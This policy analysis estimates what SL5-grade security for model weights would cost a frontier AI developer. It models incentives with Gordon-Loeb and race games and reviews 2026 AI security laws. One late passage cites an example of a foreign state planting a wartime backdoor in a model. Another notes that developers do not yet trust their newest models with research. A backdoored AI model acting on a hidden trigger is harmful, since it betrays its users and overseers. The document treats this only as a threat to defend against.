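Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The expenses included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges, the company was spending at a rate of about $62 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*.

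Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That comes to about $1.2 million a year per employee, much of it in shares. The true average was higher, because the company had fewer employees in the first half.

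The imagined developer uses rounded versions of these figures:

- It spends $60 billion a year, including $40 billion on computing.
- Half of the computing, worth $20 billion, goes to research, and the other half serves customers.
- It has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, at an average of $1.2 million each.
- It uses four gigawatts of computing capacity, two of them for research.

The capacity figure is based on Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, which estimates that owning and running one gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year. At that price, $40 billion would pay for 4.7 gigawatts, but a company that rents would get less because it also pays its suppliers' profit. The even split between research and customers is a guess.

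"Securing everything" here means securing all research. Customers would use less capable models outside the air gap. The estimate leaves out any sales lost as a result, which could exceed all the costs it includes.

### Money

The shell of an AI data centre costs roughly $8 million to $14 million a megawatt, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. This estimate uses the midpoint, $11 million. The Corps of Engineers' formula for secure buildings implied an extra $2.7 million a megawatt, or about 25%. The middle case therefore adds 25% to the cost of the shell, while the low and high cases add 10% and 50%.

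For two gigawatts, the developer or its landlords would pay an extra $2.2 billion up front in the low case, $5.5 billion in the middle case or $11 billion in the high case. Epoch AI counts 13% of a building's price as its yearly cost, including the cost of capital. At that rate, the extra cost is $290 million, $720 million or $1.4 billion a year. The up-front difference between the middle and high cases would also pay for about $360,000 of shielding per rack, if each rack draws 130 kilowatts.

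Even the high figure is modest because buildings are a small part of a data centre's cost. The consulting firm McKinsey expects about 15% of investment in AI infrastructure to go to land, materials and site development, and another 25% to power and related equipment.

Landlords would probably pay for the hardening first. They would add the cost to the rent, and might charge more if they doubted that the next tenant would want a shielded building. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Its total commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, are about $895 billion. A developer with contracts like these would need to write the security requirements into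 them before construction starts.

Spare computers could cost more than the buildings. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has software that distributes its work among different chips at several cloud companies. A developer with such a system can move capacity from research to customers when demand is high. It couldn't do this with computers behind an air gap, so it would need more of them to handle the same peaks. The estimate adds nothing, 5% or 25% to the $20 billion research computing bill for spare computers. The 25% is the extra capacity a data centre would need if it were available only 80% of the time.

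The company would also need more engineers. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, notes that researchers depend on a long list of outside programs, many maintained by independent developers. Rewriting these in-house takes staff, and the new versions may contain more undiscovered flaws because fewer people have used them. Anthropic once forecast that 5% to 10% of its employees would work on security for its much lower ASL-3 standard. The estimate assumes that SL5 would require a further 5%, 10% or 20% of the workforce, at a cost of $300 million, $600 million or $1.2 billion.

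Suppliers have to improve their security too. CMMC Level 3 costs a larger company about $11 million a year. If the developer pays this for 5, 20 or 50 important suppliers, the total is $56 million, $223 million or $557 million a year.

Guards, offices and vetting cost little by comparison. A guard force like a nuclear plant's costs $15 million a year per site, and the three cases assume 3, 6 and 12 sites. Secure offices for 1,000 researchers would cost $150 million to build in the middle case, or about $20 million a year. Private vetting might cost one, three or ten times the government's $5,890 per investigation. Even if the company vetted all 1,000 researchers every year at the highest price, it would pay only $59 million a year.

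### Talent

Some researchers would leave or fail the vetting. The low and middle cases assume private vetting and the loss of 50 and 100 people, respectively. The high case assumes government clearances and the loss of 370, the more optimistic earlier estimate of how many researchers would be ineligible or unwilling. If recruiting and training each replacement costs a year's pay, the company would spend $60 million, $120 million or $444 million in the first year.

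New recruits would also have to wait to be vetted. If the company hires 500 researchers a year and they do half their normal work while they wait, each month of waiting costs $25 million a year. Hiring 500 is plausible, given that Anthropic's whole workforce grew from about 940 to 5,300 in 21 months. Private vetting might take one month or three, which would cost $25 million or $75 million a year. A top-secret clearance takes about eight months, which would cost $200 million a year.

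Finally, the company might have to pay people more to accept windowless rooms, travel reports and restrictions on publishing. No published figure shows how much more. For 1,000 researchers, a 5% raise would cost $60 million, a 10% raise $120 million and a 25% raise $300 million.

The three talent costs add up to $145 million, $315 million or $944 million. These totals assume that the company can find replacements. If it cannot, nobody may be available to direct the $20 million of computing that each researcher uses on average. Losing 100 researchers could then waste $2.1 billion a year.

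### Speed

The estimate uses slowdowns of 2%, 10% and 30% because no measurement is available. A 10% slowdown means the company finishes 10% less research in a year with the same people and computers. The slowdown might be as low as 2% if software approved most code within minutes. It could also exceed 30%, since South Korea's fintech association claimed that network separation had cut productivity by more than half.

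*Implications of the AI security gap* gives a reason to expect the slowdown to grow. Under strict security, researchers may not be able to use the newest models freely to speed up their own work, because the company does not yet trust those models. The loss was small when models were weak assistants, but it becomes serious once they do much of the research. The draft SL5 standard would reduce the loss by letting AI models run experiments in confined machines.

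One way to value the slowdown is to count the resources it wastes. The imagined company spends $21.2 billion a year on research computing and researchers' pay, so a 2% slowdown wastes $424 million a year, a 10% slowdown $2.1 billion and a 30% slowdown $6.4 billion. Making up the lost work would cost more. At a 30% slowdown, the company completes 70% as much work, so it would need 43% more people and computers to return to its old pace, at a cost of about $9.1 billion a year.

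This method assumes that computers become less productive along with the people. If the company could run other useful experiments during the delays, a 10% slowdown would waste only researchers' time, worth $120 million. The true cost is probably between $120 million and $2.1 billion, depending on whether the company's research is limited more by a shortage of ideas or of chips.

The other way is to count the lead lost to a rival that keeps its old pace. After a year, the developer would be about one week further behind with a 2% slowdown, five weeks with 10% and 16 weeks with 30%. Five weeks is a little less than the six-week delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November.

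A company's accounts don't show the sales lost in those weeks, because they record only what it sold, not what it would have sold with a better model. As a rough illustration, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, or about 13.7% a month. If that growth had run five weeks late, Anthropic would have sold about 14% less, losing $2.4 billion in revenue in one quarter. But sales also depend on prices, marketing and available computing, and Anthropic would have avoided some costs by serving fewer customers.

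The value of a lead also depends on how close the rival is. Five weeks would matter little if the rival were a year behind, but the developer could lose many customers if the two were almost level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth partly on a period when its models compared less well with others in practice. He also takes the filing to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. If that is right, a short delay at the wrong moment could lose the developer far more than a quarter's sales, though a company has reason to stress such ambitions in a filing written for investors.

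Security can protect a lead as well as reduce it. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign competitor, and theft would erase the whole lead. A 10% slowdown would set the developer back 1.2 months a year, so SL5 would, on average, save more of the lead than it used up if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. That protection does not help the developer stay ahead of an American rival that has weaker security and would never steal the model.

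### The results

Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, followed by their share of the imagined company's $60 billion in yearly spending. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Cost | All research, low | All research, middle | All research, high | Small core, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened buildings | 0.29 (0.5%) | 0.72 (1.2%) | 1.43 (2.4%) | 0.18 (0.3%) |
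| Spare computing | 0 | 1.00 (1.7%) | 5.00 (8.3%) | 0.25 (0.4%) |
| Security engineers | 0.30 (0.5%) | 0.60 (1.0%) | 1.20 (2.0%) | 0.30 (0.5%) |
| Suppliers | 0.06 (0.1%) | 0.22 (0.4%) | 0.56 (0.9%) | 0.22 (0.4%) |
| Guards, offices and vetting | 0.06 (0.1%) | 0.13 (0.2%) | 0.28 (0.5%) | 0.03 (0.1%) |
| **Money** | **0.70 (1.2%)** | **2.67 (4.4%)** | **8.47 (14.1%)** | **0.98 (1.6%)** |
| **Talent** | **0.15 (0.2%)** | **0.32 (0.5%)** | **0.94 (1.6%)** | **0.02 (under 0.1%)** |
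| **Speed, as wasted resources** | **0.42 (0.7%)** | **2.12 (3.5%)** | **6.36 (10.6%)** | **0.53 (0.9%)** |
| **Total** | **1.27 (2.1%)** | **5.10 (8.5%)** | **15.77 (26.3%)** | **1.53 (2.5%)** |
| Lead lost after one year | 1 week | 5 weeks | 16 weeks | 9 days |

The high case assumes that every cost turns out high at once. That is unlikely but plausible, because a badly designed system could easily leave computers idle, slow researchers down and drive some of them away.

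Working more slowly adds no new spending, because the company already pays for the people and computers it would use less well. In the middle case, the new spending is the $3 billion a year counted under money and talent, or about $750 million a quarter. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15% in the third quarter. An extra $750 million would have reduced it to about 11%.

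A company in Anthropic's position could afford that. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of commitments due in the next 12 months, according to Sacra. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts.

### What changes the result most

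The research slowdown affects the total more than any other assumption. Raising it from 2% to 30% adds $5.9 billion a year if everything else stays at its middle value. Spare computing comes second, with a range of $5 billion. The cost of hardening the buildings, which an engineer could estimate most easily, has a range of only $1.1 billion.

The total also depends heavily on the share of computing used for research, because that share determines how much the company has to protect. The middle total would fall to about $3.2 billion if research used a quarter of the computing instead of half, and would rise to $7 billion if it used three-quarters.

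If the other middle values stay the same, money is the largest of the three costs until the slowdown reaches about 13%, and speed is the largest above that. Talent is the smallest unless the slowdown is below 1.5%. If the company could keep its isolated computers as busy as the rest, speed would become the largest cost at a slowdown of about 8%.

This ranking depends on two assumptions. If researchers' delays left no computers idle, lost speed would cost the company less than direct spending, even at a 30% slowdown. If the company could not replace the researchers it lost, their departures would cost more than direct spending once about 126 had left. A citizenship rule for all research posts would exclude roughly 300 to 600 researchers, so the choice between private vetting and government clearances could matter more than how much the company spends on construction.

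### Securing only a small core

The cheaper option protects the weights of the most capable models inside a core and leaves most research outside it. The estimate assumes that the core uses 500 megawatts, a quarter of the research capacity, at two sites. It also assumes that fifty people receive full vetting and that the 10% slowdown affects only the quarter of research that needs the core.

This would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 30% of the cost of securing all research. The company still has to design a secure network and check the same kinds of equipment, so the estimate only halves the number of extra engineers and keeps all 20 suppliers. But the cost of talent almost disappears, because the company needs to replace only about five people.

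Work inside the core might slow down more than average because of the ban on interactive coding. If it slowed by 30%, the total would rise to about $2.6 billion, still half the cost of securing everything.

A small core saves money but leaves a serious gap in protection, because most researchers would remain on networks connected to the internet, where a state could steal their methods. It also falls short of the draft SL5 standard, whose air gap extends well beyond the weight enclaves. A small core would be good value for a developer that feared only the theft of a finished model. But if the developer expected a foreign competitor to have enough chips to train its own models, it would be paying $1.5 billion a year to protect only part of its lead.

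### Published estimates

The closest published figure is from Nevo, who writes in a proposal for a national effort that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Nevo does not say how much computing they would contain or how the money would be divided. At the price Amazon announced for its government data centres, two gigawatts would cost about $76 billion including the computers, which is consistent with Nevo's figure. But Nevo's figure appears to cover whole facilities, whereas the $5.5 billion in the middle case covers only the extra construction needed to secure them. There appears to be no comparable published figure for SL4.

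Nevo proposes that the government own the facilities and start with small pilots that run finished models but do not train new ones. The pilots would let engineers find expensive mistakes before anyone built at full scale. They could also house a model in an emergency if developers realized only after training it that it needed protection.

Nevo also argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because companies need not use them immediately. By this estimate, a developer would pay about $1.6 billion a year in the middle case to be ready for SL5. That would cover hardening its buildings and offices, hiring the engineers, vetting its researchers and preparing its suppliers, while it kept working as it does now. Until it started using SL5, it would avoid the slowdown and the spare computers, but its models would not have SL5 protection.

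## Whether a developer in a race would adopt it unforced

The imagined developer could probably afford SL5, but a for-profit company would pay for it only if going without would cost more. That depends on how much of the damage from a theft the developer itself would bear, and on how far the security would put it behind its rivals.

### One company on its own

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, v is the chance of a breach without extra security, L is the loss from a breach, and z is the amount the company spends. S(z,v) is the chance of a breach after it has spent z. If an attack is certain to come, the company should choose the z that maximises

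[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The part before the minus z is the expected loss that security prevents, and z is the cost of that security. Each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so the company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a developer faces a 20% chance of a theft that would cost it $20 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion. If spending $1 billion on security lowers the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls by $2 billion. A second billion might lower the chance only to 6.7%, reducing the expected loss by about another $670 million, which is less than the extra spending. On these assumptions, which follow one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions, the best amount to spend is $1 billion.

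Nobody knows the shape of S for an AI developer. But for the two broad families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best z is always below about 37% of the expected loss, vL. That puts the ceiling at about $1.5 billion a year, slightly less than the middle estimate for protecting a small core and less than a third of the $5.1 billion for protecting all research.

A stolen model could also harm people unconnected to the developer, for example if a state used it to attack hospitals or power grids. If the total loss were $200 billion, the ceiling would rise to about $15 billion, and the best amount to spend, under the example's breach function, would be $5.3 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, also adds other people's losses to the company's own. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018)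 says that it can be rational for a company to ignore those losses and underinvest.

The 37% rule does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that satisfy the original assumptions but make the optimal spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it could come close to 100%. The rule also assumes that every extra dollar buys a little more protection, but a partly completed air gap protects very little. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that if the fixed costs are large enough, the company should spend nothing.

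Their model also covers only one period and one threat, and its attacker does not change tactics when defences improve. They did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses, so the $200 billion example falls outside its intended use.

Even so, a company that weighs only its own average losses should never spend more on security than its whole expected loss, here $4 billion. It would refuse to pay $5.1 billion even for perfect protection, unless it expected a theft to cost it more than about $25 billion. It might pay $1.5 billion for a small core if that cut the chance of a theft costing it $20 billion by at least eight percentage points.

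Gordon and Loeb also show that a company may be right to spend little on its most vulnerable information, because the money would hardly reduce the chance of a breach. Their example is a plan to sell part of a business, which too many people could leak. An AI developer's research methods may be similar, since hundreds of employees discuss them. A developer could reasonably guard its weights and accept that many of its ideas will leak.

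### Two companies in a race

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. They have equal chances, so each expects to win 50. SL5 costs 2. A developer that adopts it alone also falls behind, which lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 40% and raises its rival's to 60%. If both adopt it, they slow down equally and their chances stay even.

An unprotected developer expects to lose T through theft, while a protected one loses nothing. T is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage, so a 20% chance of losing 30 makes T equal to 6, and a 50% chance makes it 15.

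If neither developer adopts SL5, each expects 50 − T. If both do, each expects 48, so both gain if T exceeds 2. But a developer that adopts it alone expects 38, which is better than 50 − T only if T exceeds 12. When T is between 2 and 12, both would be better off if both adopted SL5, but neither will adopt it alone.

The tables show what each developer expects, with A's result before B's.

| T = 6 | B adopts SL5 | B does not |
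|---|---|---|
| **A adopts SL5** | 48, 48 | 38, 54 |
| **A does not** | 54, 38 | 44, 44 |

| T = 15 | B adopts SL5 | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts SL5** | 48, 48 | 38, 45 |
| **A does not** | 45, 38 | 35, 35 |

When T is 6, A and B each do better without SL5 whatever the other does, so both end up with 44, though they would have had 48 if both had adopted it. When T is 15, each does better with SL5 whatever the other does, so both would adopt it without being forced.

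Lost speed accounts for 10 of the 12 points that T has to exceed, and money for the other 2. If SL5 lowered a developer's chance of winning by 3 points instead of 10, the developer would adopt it alone once T exceeded 5. If the rivals were so close that SL5 lowered that chance by 20 points, T would have to exceed 22. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would actually lower it.

A more valuable prize does not solve the problem, because it also increases the loss from falling behind. If the prize doubled to 200 and T doubled from 6 to 12, a developer still would not adopt SL5 alone, because T would have to exceed 22.

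### How rivalry reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow the team down. The teams' "enmity" ranges from 0, if they do not care who wins, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

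Suppose skill can make as much difference to the race as skipping precautions, and no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

If the two bitter rivals learn each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. This suggests that a developer far ahead of its rivals might adopt strong security voluntarily, but one with a rival close behind would not.

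The model by Armstrong and colleagues is an imperfect comparison for theft, because a disaster in the model wipes out the winner's gains as well as everyone else's. A developer could stay in business after a state stole its weights, and might lose very little, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

Intelligence-grade security would also hide each developer's progress from the others, which should reduce risk-taking in most versions of the 2013 model. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that recent work by Fudenberg and Koh on two competing firms found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The two results may be compatible. Not knowing rivals' progress can reduce risk-taking when each team chooses its precautions once, but companies that have agreed to hold back need some way to see whether the others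 are doing so.

### Could rivals adopt it together?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe this kind of race as a collective action problem: all the companies would prefer general caution, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
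- The gains from joint caution are large.
- A company that is cautious alone loses little.
- A company that cheats gains little.
- The result is bad for everyone if nobody cooperates.

When T is 6, A would gain 6 by not adopting SL5, even if it were certain that B would adopt it. Repeated competition could remove that incentive. Suppose the companies compete for a new prize every year, and B drops SL5 for good once it sees that A has dropped it. A gains 6 in the first year but loses 4 in every later year, so two years later it is worse off overall.

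That threat works only if the race lasts long enough and B can see what A is doing. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Developers also keep many details of their security secret, so a rival might not discover for a long time that a developer had stopped paying for it.

Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may not matter much, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, SL5 would reduce a developer's chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points, and the developer could more easily justify adopting it alone.

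They argue that in older industries, regulation, liability and customers have kept companies from competing by neglecting safety. Observers generally consider INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspection organisation, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that INPO has an agreement with the nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties. A purely private pact among AI developers would lack a regulator's support.

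### What a theft would cost the developer

T could be much larger if the stolen model went to a competitor. According to *AI Security Priorities*, theft could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race. A foreign company that received the weights could sell a similar service or use the model to speed up its own research.

But that would hurt the developer's American rival too, and a thief may need only one of two similar models. Suppose both developers lose 15 if a thief gets either model. A developer that adopts SL5 alone still suffers the theft and expects 23, compared with 35 if neither adopts it. If both adopt it, each expects 48, compared with 45 for a developer that drops it while its rival keeps it. Each therefore wants SL5 only if the other has it too. In this version confidence does matter, because a developer should adopt SL5 only if it is more than 80% sure that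 its rival will.

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, makes securing the model's weights less valuable. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called the practice "the core" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic had disclosed in February, according to Just Security, that three Chinese developers set up over 24,000 fake accounts and drew more than 16 million answers from Claude.

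Shielded rooms don't stop a competitor from posing as a customer and copying the model's answers. T should therefore include only the harm that stealing the weights would add. If theft would do a developer 15 in harm, but competitors can already do 9 of that by copying answers, protecting the weights prevents only 6. The T = 6 table then applies instead of the T = 15 table, and the developer no longer adopts SL5 alone.

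The weights keep some of their value because distilled copies are imperfect. A White House memo said that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Outsiders also can't distill a model they can't query. The draft SL5 standard would keep covered models off public networks, so distillation would matter much less for those models than for the ones a developer sells.

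Other defences make more sense for models on sale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies recommend detecting and blocking copying, changing the model's responses to suspected copiers, and sharing intelligence between companies. None of these needs an air gap, and a developer with a limited security budget might reasonably pay for them first.

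A developer may also underestimate T because it does not notice thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research said he expected that weights had already been stolen. He argued that most state attacks go undetected, because most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of breaches. His argument makes an unnoticed theft plausible but does not show that one took place. Whether or not one did, managers who have never seen a theft may find it hard to justify a visible, daily slowdown in research.

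Customers could make up for this by paying more for secure models. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will be more cautious than consumers. But a business customer has more reason to worry about its own data than about a foreign agency's copy of the weights, which wouldn't interrupt its service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a model provider may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits. The paper covers problems such as toxic content and misinformation, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to theft, since weight security protects many people who aren't customers.

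Insurers could charge well-protected developers less, and investors could value them more highly. CNAS treats AI insurance as a market that policymakers still need to encourage, and wants developers to disclose more so that investors and customers can influence them. It warns that companies' internal use of AI is harder to scrutinise. If developers keep their best models for their own research, as the draft SL5 standard predicts, market pressure will be weakest for the models that most need protection.

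### What this predicts for SL3, SL4 and SL5

SL3 should pay for itself, because it protects a developer from criminals and disgruntled employees, whose thefts would hurt the company directly, and most of its measures barely slow research. The staff that Anthropic once forecast for its similar ASL-3 standard would cost $300 million to $600 million a year at the imagined developer's pay rates, well below the $1.5 billion ceiling. Outside reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, which is roughly the level we would expect them to reach out of self-interest.

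SL4 is harder to predict. A developer might adopt it alone if it had a comfortable lead or feared that a state would pass its weights to a competitor. Otherwise, it would probably adopt only the measures that researchers hardly notice. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but does not promise to reach it alone, as a company would if it thought its situation resembled the T = 6 table.

A developer in a close race is unlikely to adopt SL5 alone unless it expects to lose a great deal from theft. No developer has adopted it, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because the necessary chips do not exist yet. Developers' written promises are better evidence, because they include exceptions for competition.

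The Palisade director predicted much the same pattern in his 2024 talk. He thought existing incentives might take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's budget, which is more than the 26% in the high case estimated earlier. He placed most developers between SL2 and SL3 at the time, so the two leading companies have moved up less than one level in almost three years.

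The Pentagon's suppliers are a useful comparison because many of them neglected ordinary, available controls. Much of the harm from stolen defence data fell on the military, so T was small for the supplier, and one that skipped the controls could bid less for the next contract. AI developers have a stronger reason to reach SL3 because the weights belong to them. They may behave more like the suppliers when the likely thief is a state that would use a model against other people.

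In these models, companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make that assumption as a worst case. They do not find it plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. Anthropic's six-week delay, partly for security, shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time without being forced. But in the middle estimate, SL5 would put a developer about five weeks further behind every year, so Anthropic would have to accept a similar delay each year while its rivals did not.

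## Who should pay

No law in force in December 2026 requires every leading AI developer to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to describe their security, so it is still unsettled who should pay for SL4 or SL5. Developers, taxpayers or government buyers could pay. Agencies could also supply some of the protection themselves, or governments could attach conditions to public money.

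### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to imposing a general duty. Under its AI Act, the provider of a very capable general-purpose model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Each signatory sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders, outsiders without state backing and any other attackers it expects. That puts the minimum near SL3. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide sales, or about $2 billion for a company that sells $68 billion a year.

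California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Because each developer chooses its own security level, it has a reason to promise little. A company that reaches only SL3 risks a fine if it promised SL4, but not if it promised SL3. Developers must also report serious incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign agency could therefore copy a model and use it quietly without triggering a report.

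New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds outside audits. All three laws rely on transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but none sets a security level.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the defence secretary to write security rules, but only for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. The strictest rules must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, and they cover model weights, source code, training data and research methods. The secretary must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and build on existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible. Congress set no deadline for finishing the rules, and seven months later the Pentagon suspended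 most CMMC inspections.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but CFR, a think tank, reports that Trump withdrew it over concern that the wait would help China. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October, but still calls it a de facto licensing system.

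| Law or order | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on security | Sets a level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force | "Adequate" protection against attackers the developer names | A general duty, with no fixed level for states |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework; report some incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same as California | No |
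| US defence act, section 1513 | Enacted December 2025 | Pentagon to write rules for its AI contractors | Yes, for those contractors |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Nothing on how developers guard their models | No |

Several bills would go further. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a House bill that would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including how they protect weights. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and developers would have to report any theft of weights, even if it harmed no one. The bill would also override the three state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee in July.

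Other proposals are narrower. The American AI Security Act, introduced in September, would have the NSA examine what a model could help attackers do, but not how well its developer guards it. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have federal auditors examine how developers protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting duties for the Pentagon's large AI contractors but make its guidance voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

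### Developers pay, because the law makes them

Developers choose to build models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and they keep the profits. The largest can also afford to guard their models. In the middle estimate, SL5 for all research would cost the hypothetical developer 8.5% of its spending, and SL5 for only a small core would cost 2.5%. The main obstacle to a developer adopting such security alone is that it would fall behind its rivals. If the law applied to every American developer at once, none would fall behind the others by complying. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require stronger security.

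Mitch and colleagues object that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and help foreign developers that don't have to follow them.

The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds meant to spare small companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The spending minimums average about $333 million and $3.3 billion a year. Securing 20 important suppliers, at an estimated $223 million a year, would take two-thirds of the development budget of a company at the "large" minimum, but only 7% at the "very large" minimum. For the imagined developer, the same cost is less than half a percent of its spending.

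A small company would probably have fewer suppliers, but much of the cost of SL5 would not shrink with the company's size. A high revenue threshold would spare small companies that cost. But if one of them trained a dangerous model cheaply, the exemption would leave the model poorly guarded, and thieves would want it regardless of the company's revenue. The government could instead apply the rule to every model above a certain capability and help small companies pay.

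The objection about foreign rivals depends on whether they are catching up through their own work or by theft. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and SL5 slows it by five weeks a year. A foreign rival that kept its old pace and stole nothing would close the gap in about five years. But if the rival was likely to steal the model without SL5, SL5 could preserve more of the lead than the delay used up.

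In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They would pay for much of the checking and bear the cost of the delay.

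David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that only its biggest members can afford. Anthropic would find the rules easier to afford than a start-up would. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be odd if its only aim were to hold back competitors. Whatever Amodei's motives, the plan's details would determine whether Sacks is right, especially the thresholds and who writes the tests. Capture can also happen after a law passes, as GAO feared when nuclear regulators dropped certain weapons from the threat that plants had to defend against.

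### The Treasury pays, because the attacker is a state

Countries normally pay for defence out of taxes, because it protects everyone and no individual could buy it alone. Nuclear operators, for instance, do not have to defend their plants against enemy states. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the US government must treat the security of the leading developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

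The eight proposals are addressed to the president, who can use existing powers and budgets to tell agencies to share intelligence, vet staff or test defences, but can't spend tens of billions of dollars that Congress has not approved. Calling security a national responsibility doesn't settle who pays, because the federal government could meet that responsibility by ordering companies to buy the protection themselves.

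Nevo gives an example of harm that a developer would hardly notice. A foreign state might plant a backdoor in a model and save the backdoor for a war. It wouldn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a search for it.

In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, counting everybody's losses raised the best amount to spend from $1 billion to $5.3 billion a year. The public-good argument applies to the extra $4.3 billion. If the Treasury paid the whole $5.3 billion, the first $1 billion would be a windfall for the developer, which would have spent it anyway.

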